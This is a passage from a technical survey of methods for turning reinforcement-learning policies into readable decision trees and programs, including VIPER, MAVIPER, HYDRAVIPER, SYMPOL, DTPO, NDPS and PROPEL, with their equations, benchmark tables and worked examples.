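The factor *u* is gone, but ε~N~ now counts each mistake multiplied by the weight of the state. The two bounds are about the same if all mistakes happen in the most critical states, but Q-DAgger's is much tighter if they happen where little is at stake. With 200 steps, mistakes in 1% of states, and an average weight of 0.5 in those states, Q-DAgger's main term is 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 point. If the task also contains a few states where one wrong action loses everything, *u* is 200, and DAgger's main term is 400 points, more than the whole episode is worth.

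Plain agreement with the teacher can be a misleading measure of a student, as a small constructed task shows. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor with nine states on each side, and an episode lasts up to 30 steps. The right end has a prize worth 29.5 points. One step before the left end, a side exit leads down to a prize worth 30. The teacher walks eight steps left and takes the exit. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in nine of the ten states it passes through, but it misses the exit and gets nothing. A student that always goes right agrees with the teacher in one of ten states and collects 29.5 points.

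These two students differ in how much return each of their actions loses, which is *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the action *a* that the student takes. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses add up to exactly the difference in return between student and teacher. Walking right loses nothing until the last step, because the teacher could still turn around in time.

VIPER's weights are cruder because they use the worst action in each state instead of the student's action. In this task, trying to go down where there is no exit ends the episode with no reward. Every state before the two ends therefore has the same weight of 30, and weighted agreement still ranks the student that always goes left higher. More generally, when there are many actions, one terrible action that no sensible tree would choose can give a high weight to a state where mistakes do little harm. This doesn't happen with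 two actions, as in cart-pole, because the worst action is the only possible mistake.

The theory has a larger gap for trees. Both bounds rely on a result from online learning. If the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped in the policy's parameters), retraining on all the data so far does almost as well, averaged over the rounds, as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A tree's loss isn't convex, because it stays flat or jumps as a threshold moves. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm for trees offers the guarantee DAgger requires, and they describe VIPER's retraining as a heuristic. Chen and colleagues overlook this condition when they summarize VIPER and cite Ross and colleagues' result as a guarantee of a good student.

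The case for VIPER is therefore experimental. Step 6 is essential because the last tree may be no better than the one before it, so every tree has to be tested.

### Tree sizes in Pong

The perfect Pong tree with 769 nodes came from VIPER. Bastani and colleagues ran both VIPER and DAgger on the game with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and looked for the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Average score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
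|---|---|---|
| 0 (an even match) | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are about 4, 27 and 10 times smaller, which also makes them faster to verify. Even so, raising the score from 20 to 21 takes about six times as many nodes, 769 instead of 127. If someone needs to read the tree, the whole curve is worth checking before choosing the perfect score, because 127 nodes are already a lot to read and 769 are practically too many.

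### Teachers without Q-values

A deep Q-network supplies Q-values directly, but a policy-gradient network outputs only action probabilities. For these teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as a stand-in:

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi^*(s,a)$$

In a state where the teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the actions' log probabilities differ by log 99, or about 4.6. In a state where the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is about 0.4, so the first state appears about 11 times as often in the new training set.

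The formula comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. There, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, so differences between log-probabilities equal differences between Q-values. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't ensure this. The stand-in then measures how strongly the teacher's probabilities favor one action over another, which can be a lot even when the choice hardly matters. It was still good enough to extract the single-split cart-pole tree from a policy-gradient network.

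The teacher can also be a classical controller. Bastani and colleagues also wanted a cart-pole tree that is stable, meaning that the system returns to rest after a small disturbance. Their neural teacher had only learned to keep the pole from falling, so neither it nor the tree extracted from it was stable. They replaced it with an iterative linear quadratic regulator and used that controller's estimate of future costs in place of Q-values. The resulting tree kept the perfect score, and they could prove it stable near the upright position. A tree tends to inherit its teacher's strengths, so it is worth finding a teacher that has the properties the tree needs.

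### Several agents at once

Extraction gets harder when several agents have to work together. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, first ran VIPER separately for each agent while the others kept their neural policies, a method they call IVIPER. It works well if only one agent will use a tree. If all the agents will use trees, each tree has learned to cooperate with near-perfect partners but has to work with other trees, which make mistakes. This is the drift problem again, except that a partner's mistake can also lead an agent into unfamiliar states.

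MAVIPER, the second method, changes three things. First, all the trees act together when it collects data. Second, it weights each state by how much an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over the other agents' possible actions, instead of assuming that they act like their teachers. Third, it grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a level, it predicts what each agent's finished tree would do in each training state. It then discards the states in which too few agents would choose the right action, because one agent's correct action is of little use if its partners get theirs wrong.

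In one test game, two defenders must cover two targets at once so that an adversary can't tell which target is real. With trees of depth 4, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes on average against a range of opponents, compared with about 77% for MAVIPER's. The inputs used in the trees may explain the gap. Each of MAVIPER's defenders mostly used inputs about a different target, while IVIPER's defenders both concentrated on the real one, which left the other open and showed the adversary which was real.

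MAVIPER is slow, and its advantage did not hold on every task. Chen and colleagues, including Milani, developed a successor, HYDRAVIPER, which averages the Q-values of the whole team and weights each state by the difference between the best and the worst joint action. All agents on a team learn from the same weighted data, but each agent's tree is built separately. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated games and on traffic lights in two simulated German road corridors, with three intersections in Cologne and seven in Ingolstadt. All trees had a maximum depth of 4.

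| Task and measure | Neural teachers | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.67 | 160.87 | 144.35 | 144.48 |
| Physical deception, reward (higher is better) | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.94 | 22.06 | 25.85 | 16.72 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.01 | 21.51 | 24.26 | 19.77 |

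On the traffic tasks, MAVIPER had the longest average queues of any method in the table, longer than those from training each tree separately. HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER on the two games, did better on traffic, and took far less time. Cooperative navigation took MAVIPER almost six hours and HYDRAVIPER less than four minutes. The Ingolstadt traffic task took MAVIPER about 14.5 hours and HYDRAVIPER about 3.

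HYDRAVIPER's trees also outperformed their neural teachers in Ingolstadt by more than the statistical uncertainty. A tree can outperform its teacher because the final step picks the tree with the best measured performance, rather than the one that agrees with the teacher most often. In cooperative navigation, however, no method produced trees of this size that performed nearly as well as the teachers.

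HYDRAVIPER's weak point is that the number of joint actions multiplies with each additional agent. The seven Ingolstadt intersections have 1,944 joint actions. Chen and colleagues split the intersections into two neighboring groups, each with at most 72 joint actions. This reduced the running time by 20% without hurting performance.

### Signs of a bad extraction

Extraction always returns some tree, and several problems are easy to miss.

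A tree that keeps growing is one sign of trouble. *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997) describes experiments on 19 datasets with five methods of pruning (cutting away nodes that add little). Tree size often grew in direct proportion to the amount of training data, even when accuracy did not improve significantly. Removing examples at random often produced much smaller trees that were just as accurate. DAgger and VIPER add data in every round, so without a size limit their trees are likely to grow whether or not the extra nodes are useful.

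Refitting a tree on a random half of the data is a simple way to check whether it needs all its nodes. If the tree shrinks and its return doesn't fall, the extra nodes were unnecessary. If the return does depend on them, the tree may be approximating a slanted boundary with a staircase, and a better input could replace many of the nodes. The 1997 experiments also raise the question of how much of the difference between VIPER and DAgger on Pong comes from choosing the right states. VIPER's weighting removes many states from the training set, and any method that trains on fewer distinct states may produce smaller trees. Comparing VIPER with DAgger on the full dataset doesn't separate these two effects.

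A tree can have high fidelity, meaning that it usually chooses the same action as its teacher, and still earn a much lower return. Qian and colleagues extracted policies for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft softly between two flags. Their tree agreed with its deep Q-network teacher in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the teacher's return. A logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action, agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the teacher's return. It could nearly double that return only because the teacher was far from the best possible policy. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one.

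Their method is plain behavior cloning. They ran each teacher for 1,000 episodes in the Atari games and fitted the students once, without letting them act and without weighting the states. The poor tree may have failed because it drifted into states that the teacher never visited, or because its mistakes fell in critical states. Measuring fidelity on the teacher's own states can't detect either problem. Running the student and having the teacher label the states it reaches would show how much the student drifts, and weighting their disagreements by Q-values would show how much they reduce the return. Behavior cloning did work in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, where the trees kept nearly all of the teachers' return. However, the trees that Qian and colleagues print are cut off at depth three, so they are not the full trees that earned those returns.

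Some trees in that work have a single leaf and always give the same action. For Ms. Pac-Man, the data from a teacher trained with A2C, another policy-gradient method, contained 173,506 states, and the teacher chose action 8 in every one. For Road Runner, all 278,159 states had action 4. Each extracted tree matches its teacher perfectly in both fidelity and return, so a results table that lists only those percentages would make it look like a complete success. Qian and colleagues recognize that these cases carry no information. The extraction was correct, because the teacher itself always chose the same action. Counting how often each action occurs in the teacher's data quickly reveals the problem before anyone fits a tree.

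The last problem is that, even with a good teacher and careful weighting, a small tree can waste leaves on copying parts of the teacher's policy that it never uses. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) examines a tree that VIPER extracted for a 12-by-12 version of Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. The teacher often passes through the right side of the grid, so the tree has leaves for that area. But the tree is too small to reproduce the teacher's whole route and never reaches that area when it acts on its own. Giving VIPER more time does not solve the problem. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also attributes the poor results of depth-limited extraction to the teacher having learned its policy without the depth limit. An imperfect copy of an excellent policy can be much worse than the best policy that fits in a small tree.

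## Training a decision tree directly on reward

PotholeWorld, a test task from *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, shows why one might train a small tree without a teacher. An agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road and earns one point per unit, or 0.9 in the first lane. The other two lanes have potholes that each subtract 5 points. A policy that weaves around the potholes can earn about 50 points, but it needs separate rules for many stretches of road. A tree with a single leaf, "always use the first lane," earns about 45. VIPER doesn't search for this tree because it imitates a teacher that weaves, and a small tree that copies this teacher hits potholes.

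A small tree trained to imitate a perfect teacher can still perform poorly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* tested VIPER on 13 small tasks, giving it exact Q-values to learn from and limiting each tree to eight leaves. On the 12-by-12 Frozen Lake, VIPER's trees averaged 0.19 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 1. A direct search for a tree of the same size reached 0.68.

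On a task called xor, VIPER scored 0.34 and the direct search scored 1.00, but for a different reason. Eight leaves were enough for a perfect score, so the teacher's policy can't have been too complex to copy. The problem was probably CART, which picks one split at a time. In an XOR pattern, the right action depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is high, so no single split separates the actions, and CART has no basis for choosing one that would be useful later. Removing the teacher fixes this only if the new method also stops choosing splits greedily.

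### Refitting a tree to Q-values

Fitted Q iteration trains trees without a teacher by turning reinforcement learning into a series of ordinary prediction problems. In its basic form, it collects steps of experience, then repeatedly fits a new regression tree to predict the Q-value of each action. The target for each step is the reward received plus the discounted highest Q-value that the previous tree predicts for the next state.

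The version of fitted Q iteration that scored only 104.3 out of 200 on cart-pole was a hybrid. Bastani and colleagues estimated the Q-values with a small neural network and retrained a tree policy at every step, so their result is weak evidence about the basic form of the method. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) argue more generally that relearning the tree from scratch is inefficient on realistic tasks and may never converge. Each new tree changes which states the agent visits, so the data keep shifting.

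### Soft trees and what hardening costs

Silva and colleagues instead keep one tree and adjust it by gradient descent. Each node computes

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \varphi)}}$$

where β holds one weight per input, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. The node sends a share μ of the decision down its "yes" branch and the rest down its "no" branch. Every leaf holds a probability for each action, and the policy averages all the leaves, weighted by the share that reaches them. PPO can train this soft tree just as it trains a network.

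Silva and colleagues chose PPO over Q-learning after studying a chain of four states where the correct threshold is 2.5. The Q-learning update was zero at five different thresholds, only one of them correct, so training could stall at a wrong one. The policy-gradient update was zero only near 2.465.

A soft tree is hard to read because every node mixes all the inputs and every leaf contributes to every action. Hardening keeps only the input with the largest weight in each node, divides the threshold by that weight, and replaces the smooth curve with a yes-or-no test. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action. Suppose a trained node tests whether 0.9 × angle + 0.8 × angular velocity exceeds 0.09. After hardening, it tests only whether the angle exceeds 0.1 and ignores the angular velocity, even though its weight was almost as large.

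Silva and colleagues measured the cost on four tasks. They also fitted ordinary trees to recorded actions of the best policy on each task:

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural policy | Tree fitted to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II skirmish | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

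The hardened trees outperformed the trees fitted to recordings on every task, but the fitted trees used plain behavior cloning, which is a weak baseline. On Lunar Lander, the best policy in the table performed poorly after hardening.

The drop in score from hardening also varies widely between experiments. On cart-pole, Silva and colleagues' tree lost half a point, while Marton and colleagues' lost 372. Tree size may explain much of this difference. Silva and colleagues tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves and hardened the best one, whereas Marton and colleagues used trees of depth seven, which have up to 127 nodes to harden. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* leaves hardened soft trees out of its comparison because they did no better than random.

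Researchers still use soft trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) hardens them with the same largest-weight rule. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) tries to reduce how much information is lost in hardening by adding a penalty during PPO training that pushes each node to rely mainly on a few inputs.

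### Making questions into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* avoids rounding by changing the task instead of the tree. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) In the changed task, the policy receives a lower and an upper bound for each input instead of the state, and these bounds always start at 0 and 1. The agent can take an ordinary action, or it can accept a small penalty to ask a question about one input. If the second input is 0.23 and the agent asks whether it is above 0.5, the upper bound drops to 0.5. After an ordinary action, the real state changes and all the bounds go back to 0 and 1.

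Any deterministic policy for the changed task that always stops asking questions eventually is a decision tree for the original one. To write out the tree, one starts with the widest bounds and looks up the policy's action. A question becomes a node, and each possible answer gives new bounds to look up. An ordinary action becomes a leaf. A neural network can therefore do all the learning, and the tree reproduces its behavior exactly. The penalty for questions also encourages short trees. On PrereqWorld, a crafting task in which some items require others, these trees had an average depth of about 4, compared with nearly 6 for VIPER's, and earned almost the same return.

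Learning is harder in this setup because many different states share the same bounds, so the agent has to choose its questions with most of the state hidden. Agents that lack information can often do better by remembering earlier observations or by randomizing, but this policy can do neither and still be a tree. The reset also makes learning harder, because standard methods judge an action partly by the value of the next observation, which is the same set of bounds after every ordinary action. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* deals with this by training a second network that estimates values from the full state and is used only during training.

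Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, found that this isn't enough even on tiny problems. They built seven classification tasks, each with two inputs and 16 data points that a three-node tree classifies perfectly. Neither PPO nor the related method TRPO found the best tree consistently. By replacing parts of the algorithm with exact calculations, they traced most of the failure to the networks' approximations of the Q-values and the policy. They could remove the hidden-information problem for classification because actions there don't affect which data point comes next. That solution doesn't carry over to control tasks, where actions do affect what comes next.

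### Finding the provably best tree

If someone can write down every state and every transition probability, a solver can search for the best tree of a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* does this with integer programming, which optimizes a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Let *x*~s,a~ be how often the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. The solver has to

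$$\text{maximize } \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_a x_{s,a} - \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s',a,s)\,x_{s',a} = p_0(s), \qquad x_{s,a} \le \frac{\pi_{s,a}}{1-\gamma}$$

The equation requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, either by starting there, with probability *p*~0~(*s*), or by arriving from another state. In the inequality, π~s,a~ is 1 if the tree chooses action *a* in state *s* and 0 otherwise, so the frequency of any action the tree doesn't choose must be 0. Other yes-or-no variables record which input and threshold each node uses, which way each state goes at each node, and which action each leaf gives.

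The solver keeps track of the best tree found so far and an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could get. If the best tree's reward reaches that limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that size is better. With eight leaves and two hours per task, it completed this proof on 7 of the 13 tasks. The trees came close to the best unrestricted policy on 8 tasks and matched or beat VIPER on 11. In a three-dimensional navigation task, a tree that exactly copied the optimal policy needed 68 nodes, while the solver's tree did equally well with 7.

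Running time can grow exponentially. The solver took two seconds on the 4-by-4 Frozen Lake, which has 16 states, but couldn't finish its proof in two hours on the 12-by-12 version, which has only 144. Tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, required 218,175 constraints, and when time ran out the solver's tree scored 0.43, well below the 0.80 of VIPER's tree.

Newer methods are faster. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) alternates between calculating the value of each state under the current tree and finding a better tree for those values. This removes the constraints that tie all the states together, so the search can run in parallel, and the paper reports a speedup of about ten times. The method guarantees the best solution to each step, but not necessarily the best tree overall. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) combines logical solvers with gradual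 pruning of the possible policies and runs orders of magnitude faster than integer programming. On a task with 1.5 million states, it shrank an existing tree by 90% while losing 1% of the best possible performance. All of these methods still need the complete transition probabilities, which rules out most games and robots.

### Refitting a tree to policy gradients

Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO (decision tree policy optimization), only needs a simulator. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, then repeats these steps:

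1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action taken.
2. For each state visited, calculate how the action probabilities should change to increase the reward.
3. Fit a new regression tree to the changed probabilities.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective, and otherwise go back to the old one.

Suppose the tree gives "left" and "right" 50% each in some state, and pushing left had an advantage of 1. A gradient step of size 1 changes the target for "left" to 73%. The gradient stops at these targets, so it never has to pass through the tree. Every ten rounds, DTPO also tests a version in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and at the end it returns the best version tested.

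DTPO's weakness is that it can forget what it has learned. A neural network retains earlier learning in its weights, but DTPO builds a new tree each round from the latest batch alone, so that batch must cover everything the old tree had learned. Vos and Verwer found that batches of 10,000 steps are usually enough, though harder tasks may need 50,000. DTPO also builds each tree by greedy splitting, as CART does.

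They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. These six show the range of outcomes:

| Task | VIPER | VIPER's teacher (deep Q-network) | DTPO | Neural policy trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367.10 | 305.57 | 493.75 | 492.62 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207.49 | −153.76 | −628.49 | −149.29 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 by 12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 | 53.20 |
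| Tiger and antelope | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Vos and Verwer attribute the pattern to the type of learning, with VIPER doing well where Q-learning does and DTPO doing well where policy gradients do. This explanation fits most of the table, but not tic-tac-toe or Pendulum. In tic-tac-toe, VIPER had an almost perfect teacher and still did worse than DTPO, probably because 16 leaves can't represent the teacher's policy. In Pendulum, DTPO did badly even though PPO, a policy-gradient method, trained an excellent network.

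Even if a better small tree exists, a particular training method may not find it. The integer-programming work showed that imitation wastes leaves on Frozen Lake. With 16 leaves instead of 8, however, VIPER nearly matched its teacher on that task, while DTPO rarely reached the goal.

### SYMPOL

SYMPOL, the method by Marton and colleagues, uses a hard tree to choose actions throughout training and still adjusts it by gradient descent. To make this possible, they write a tree of depth *d* as a sum over its leaves:

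$$\pi(s) = \sum_{l} a_l \prod_{j=1}^{d} \left[(1 - p_{l,j})\,S_{l,j}(s) + p_{l,j}\,(1 - S_{l,j}(s))\right]$$

Here *a*~l~ holds the action probabilities at leaf *l*, and *S*~l,j~ is the result of the *j*-th test on the way to that leaf, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The constant *p*~l,j~ is 0 if the path to the leaf follows the "yes" branch of that test and 1 if it follows the "no" branch. The product is 1 for the leaf that the state reaches and 0 for all the others, so the sum equals the output of an ordinary tree.

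Each test has the form

$$S(s) = \text{round}\left(\sigma(\iota \cdot s - \iota \cdot \tau)\right)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function from soft trees and τ holds a separate threshold for every input. The vector ι is one-hot, meaning that it has a 1 for the chosen input and 0 everywhere else. To get it, SYMPOL stores a score for each input and picks the highest. If a cart-pole node has scores of 0.2 for position, 0.1 for velocity, 0.9 for angle and 0.7 for angular velocity, it tests the angle. If the angle is 0.05 and the threshold 0.02, σ(0.03) is about 0.51, which rounds to 1, and the state takes the "yes" branch.

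Rounding and picking the highest score both have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. SYMPOL therefore uses a straight-through gradient, which means it applies these operations when it chooses an action but skips them when it calculates the gradient. In the example, σ has a slope of about 0.25, so the threshold gets a nonzero gradient even though a tiny change to it would leave the action the same. The scores get gradients too, and if the score for angular velocity rises above the score for the angle, the node switches to testing angular velocity and already has a threshold for it. All the nodes can change at once, which greedy splitting doesn't allow. The reason to use the straight-through gradient is that it works in experiments, but it isn't the true gradient of the return, so an update may make the tree worse.

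PPO also needs estimates of how good each state is. SYMPOL gets these from an ordinary neural network, which can be as complex as necessary because the finished policy doesn't include it. For continuous actions, each leaf gives the mean of a normal distribution instead of a probability for each action.

Stability is the main difficulty, because changes near the top of a tree are disruptive. SYMPOL collects more experience per update as training goes on, doubling the amount in stages up to 128 times the initial setting. Small batches let the tree change quickly while it is still bad. Later, when episodes last longer and contain more varied situations, large batches keep one unusual episode from rearranging the tree. The batches for calculating gradients grow at the same rate. SYMPOL also keeps shrinking the input scores and leaf values toward zero, so that training can still change any choice.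 Marton and colleagues found that removing any one of these features lowered the average return on the control tasks.

### SYMPOL's results

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with trees extracted from neural policies by a version of VIPER that does not weight states. Each number is an average over five training runs with five test episodes each. The last five tasks are small grid worlds, where the return is at most 1.

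| Task | SYMPOL | Extracted, depth 5 | Extracted, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 | 241 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −323 | −1251 | −854 | −1343 | −191 |
| Empty room, random start | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.845 | 0.662 | 0.963 |
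| Door and key | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.654 | 0.963 |
| Lava gap, size 5 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.262 | 0.951 |
| Lava gap, size 7 | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.799 | 0.381 | 0.760 |
| Lava crossing (DistShift) | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.932 | 0.951 |

SYMPOL clearly beat the extracted trees on five tasks: cart-pole, Lunar Lander, Pendulum, the empty room and the larger lava gap. On the others, the best extracted tree did about as well or slightly better. Marton and colleagues also ran full VIPER on the tasks with discrete actions and got almost the same results as with the simplified version.

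On the five control tasks, SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, counting leaves, with task averages ranging from 23.4 for Mountain Car to 78.6 for Acrobot. The extracted trees averaged 60.3 nodes at depth 5 and 291.6 at depth 8. The hardened soft trees averaged only 16.5, but they performed so badly that their size hardly matters. SYMPOL's trees start with 255 nodes, and most are later removed because they repeat a test whose result is already determined by an earlier node or test for impossible values. Training takes less than 30 seconds per million steps, about as long as for a neural network.

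Two details of the comparison favor SYMPOL. Marton and colleagues tuned SYMPOL's settings for the tree's return but the teachers' settings for the network's return, and the network with the highest return isn't necessarily the easiest to copy. The large gap on Pendulum may also come partly from the continuous actions, which a tree with fixed outputs approximates in steps. In Vos and Verwer's version, which allows only full torque in either direction, VIPER's 16-leaf tree scored −207, better than SYMPOL's −323 on the continuous version. The two experiments differ in other ways, but extraction evidently can work on this task.

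SYMPOL's limits are clearer on Lunar Lander, where it beat every other readable policy but still finished almost 300 points behind the neural network. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that axis-aligned trees suit grid worlds with distinct categories better than tasks governed by physics.

Replacing PPO with the less stable A2C hurt extraction more than direct training. SYMPOL still scored 500 on cart-pole, while the extracted trees fell to 295 and 223. On Mountain Car, the neural policy scored 0, so there was nothing worth extracting, but SYMPOL scored 58.

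### Choosing between direct training and extraction

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes SYMPOL, gives two reasons to train trees by gradient descent. Gradient descent adjusts all the splits together instead of greedily fixing one after another, and it fits into existing methods that rely on gradients. Only the second reason is specific to training on reward. With a good teacher, gradient descent could also be used to fit a tree to the teacher's actions, which might prevent failures like the one on xor without giving up extraction.

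The choice between extraction and direct training therefore depends mostly on why a small tree might fail. If a good network already exists, extraction is the natural first step because it reuses training already done. If the extracted tree comes close to the network's return at a readable size, direct training has little to add. If it needs hundreds of nodes to get close, or if its return drops sharply under a size limit, the network's policy is probably too complex for a small tree to copy, and direct training has an advantage.

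A bad teacher network is a weaker reason to give up on extraction than Vos and Verwer's results suggest. On 3D navigation, VIPER scored zero because its deep Q-network did, but PPO trained a good network on the same task. VIPER can use that kind of network's action probabilities in place of Q-values, though Vos and Verwer didn't test this. Direct training makes more sense when no available method produces a good network, as with A2C on Mountain Car.

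For a task with a complete model and at most a few thousand states, a solver is worth running even when the plan is to use another method, because its upper limit shows how much the size restriction reduces return. Without a model, the practical check is to train trees both ways and compare their returns at the same number of nodes.

If both trees fall far short of the network, as on Lunar Lander, axis-aligned splits are a likely cause. Better inputs or slanted nodes may then help more than another training method. Slanted nodes used to require a soft tree or a teacher, but *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) trains hard trees with slanted nodes directly, using the standard algorithms PPO or SAC.

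## Searching for a program in a purpose-built language

Every node in a decision tree has the same form, so a training method only has to fill in the inputs, thresholds and actions. Programs have no standard form, so researchers have to decide which parts a program may contain. Most do this by defining a policy language, and then search the programs that its grammar can generate.

### A program that drives a racing car

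In 2018, Verma and colleagues designed a language for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering at every step. The language is built around the PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering for holding a measured quantity at a target. A PID controller adds up three corrections, one proportional to the present error (the target minus the measurement), one to the error accumulated over recent steps, and one to how fast the measurement is changing.

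In simplified notation, the grammar looks like this, with a vertical bar between alternatives:

```
controller = c1 * (present error)
           + c2 * (sum of the last five errors)
           + c3 * (previous reading - latest reading)

condition  = c0 + c1*sensor1 + c2*sensor2 + ... > 0
           | condition and condition
           | condition or condition

program    = controller
           | if condition then program else program
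```

A program can contain other programs, so if-statements can nest, up to five deep in the experiments. The search has to find the conditions, the constants, and the sensor that each controller uses.

On a difficult track called Aalborg, the search found this acceleration program (rearranged slightly here, because the original writes out the formula twice):

```
if 0.001 - position > 0 and 0.001 + position > 0:
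    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - rpm)
             + 0.01  * (sum of target - rpm, last five readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous rpm - rpm)
```

The condition holds when the car's position is between −0.001 and 0.001, almost exactly on the center line. There, the controller aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and everywhere else it aims for 0.40. Suppose the engine speed has been 0.42 for the last five readings. On the center line, the acceleration is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 + 0, or about 0.08. Elsewhere, it is about −0.08, so the car eases off. If the engine speed has just jumped from 0.41 to 0.42, the last line of the formula contributes −0.49, which outweighs the other terms. Much of the program's effect is therefore to damp sudden changes in engine speed.

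The steering program for the same track is a single PID controller with no conditions. It uses the car's position to steer toward the center line. Together, the two programs use only 2 of the 29 sensors.

### NDPS: matching a teacher instead of chasing reward

When Verma and colleagues searched this language for programs with a high return, they found none that could finish a race on Aalborg within twelve hours. Their method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), looks for programs that act like a neural teacher instead:

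1. Train a neural policy, let it drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. List program templates, which are programs with blanks in place of the constants, starting with the shortest. Fill in the blanks so that each program's actions match the teacher's. Test the closest matches on the track and start from the best one.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, label every step with the action the teacher would have taken, and add these steps to the data.
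4. Create neighbors of the current program by deleting parts of it and regrowing them from the grammar, again with blanks for the constants.
5. Fill in each neighbor's constants and keep the neighbor closest to the teacher.
6. Measure the new program's reward. Go back to step 3 until the reward stops improving.

The distance between a program *e* and the teacher *e*~N~ is

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

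where *H* is the set of recorded sensor histories. Step 3 is the idea behind DAgger, and it is essential here too. Without it, the search found no program that could complete a lap on either of the two training tracks.

NDPS fills in the blanks using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the sets of constants tried so far and the distance each produced, then uses the model to pick the next set. Bayesian optimization doesn't need a gradient, so it can be used even when the program's behavior changes abruptly.

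Bayesian optimization works less well when there are only two or three possible actions, because many different constants then produce the same actions. On cart-pole, it achieved a return of 143.21 out of 200, compared with 197.53 for the teacher. Verma and colleagues also tried a logical solver that looks for constants that reproduce as many of the teacher's choices as possible, which raised the return to 183.15. Their paper includes a cart-pole program that pushes left when the sum of recent cart positions exceeds the pole's angular velocity, and doesn't use the pole's angle. VIPER found a perfect one-split tree for a variant of this task in the same year, so a richer language does not guarantee a better policy.

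### PROPEL: keeping the teacher close to the program

NDPS depends on a fixed neural teacher, so a bad teacher produces a bad program. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) ran NDPS 25 times on each of five tracks. The programs crashed exactly as often as their teachers, in 24% of runs on the easiest track and 92% on the hardest. Even a good teacher may drive in a way that no short program can reproduce.

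Their method, PROPEL, trains the teacher and the program in turns. The teacher is the current program plus a small neural correction:

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

Here π is the program, *f* is a neural network, and λ is a small number that limits the network's influence. If the program sets the acceleration to 0.08, the network outputs 0.5, and λ is 0.1, the combined policy sets the acceleration to 0.13.

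In each round, PROPEL first keeps the program fixed and trains the network by policy gradient, so that the combination of the two drives better than the program alone. It then searches for a new program that imitates the combination, using the same kind of imitation as NDPS. This second step is called projection because it returns the policy to the set that the language can express. The combination, which acts as the teacher, never moves far from an existing program, so another program is more likely to be able to match it.

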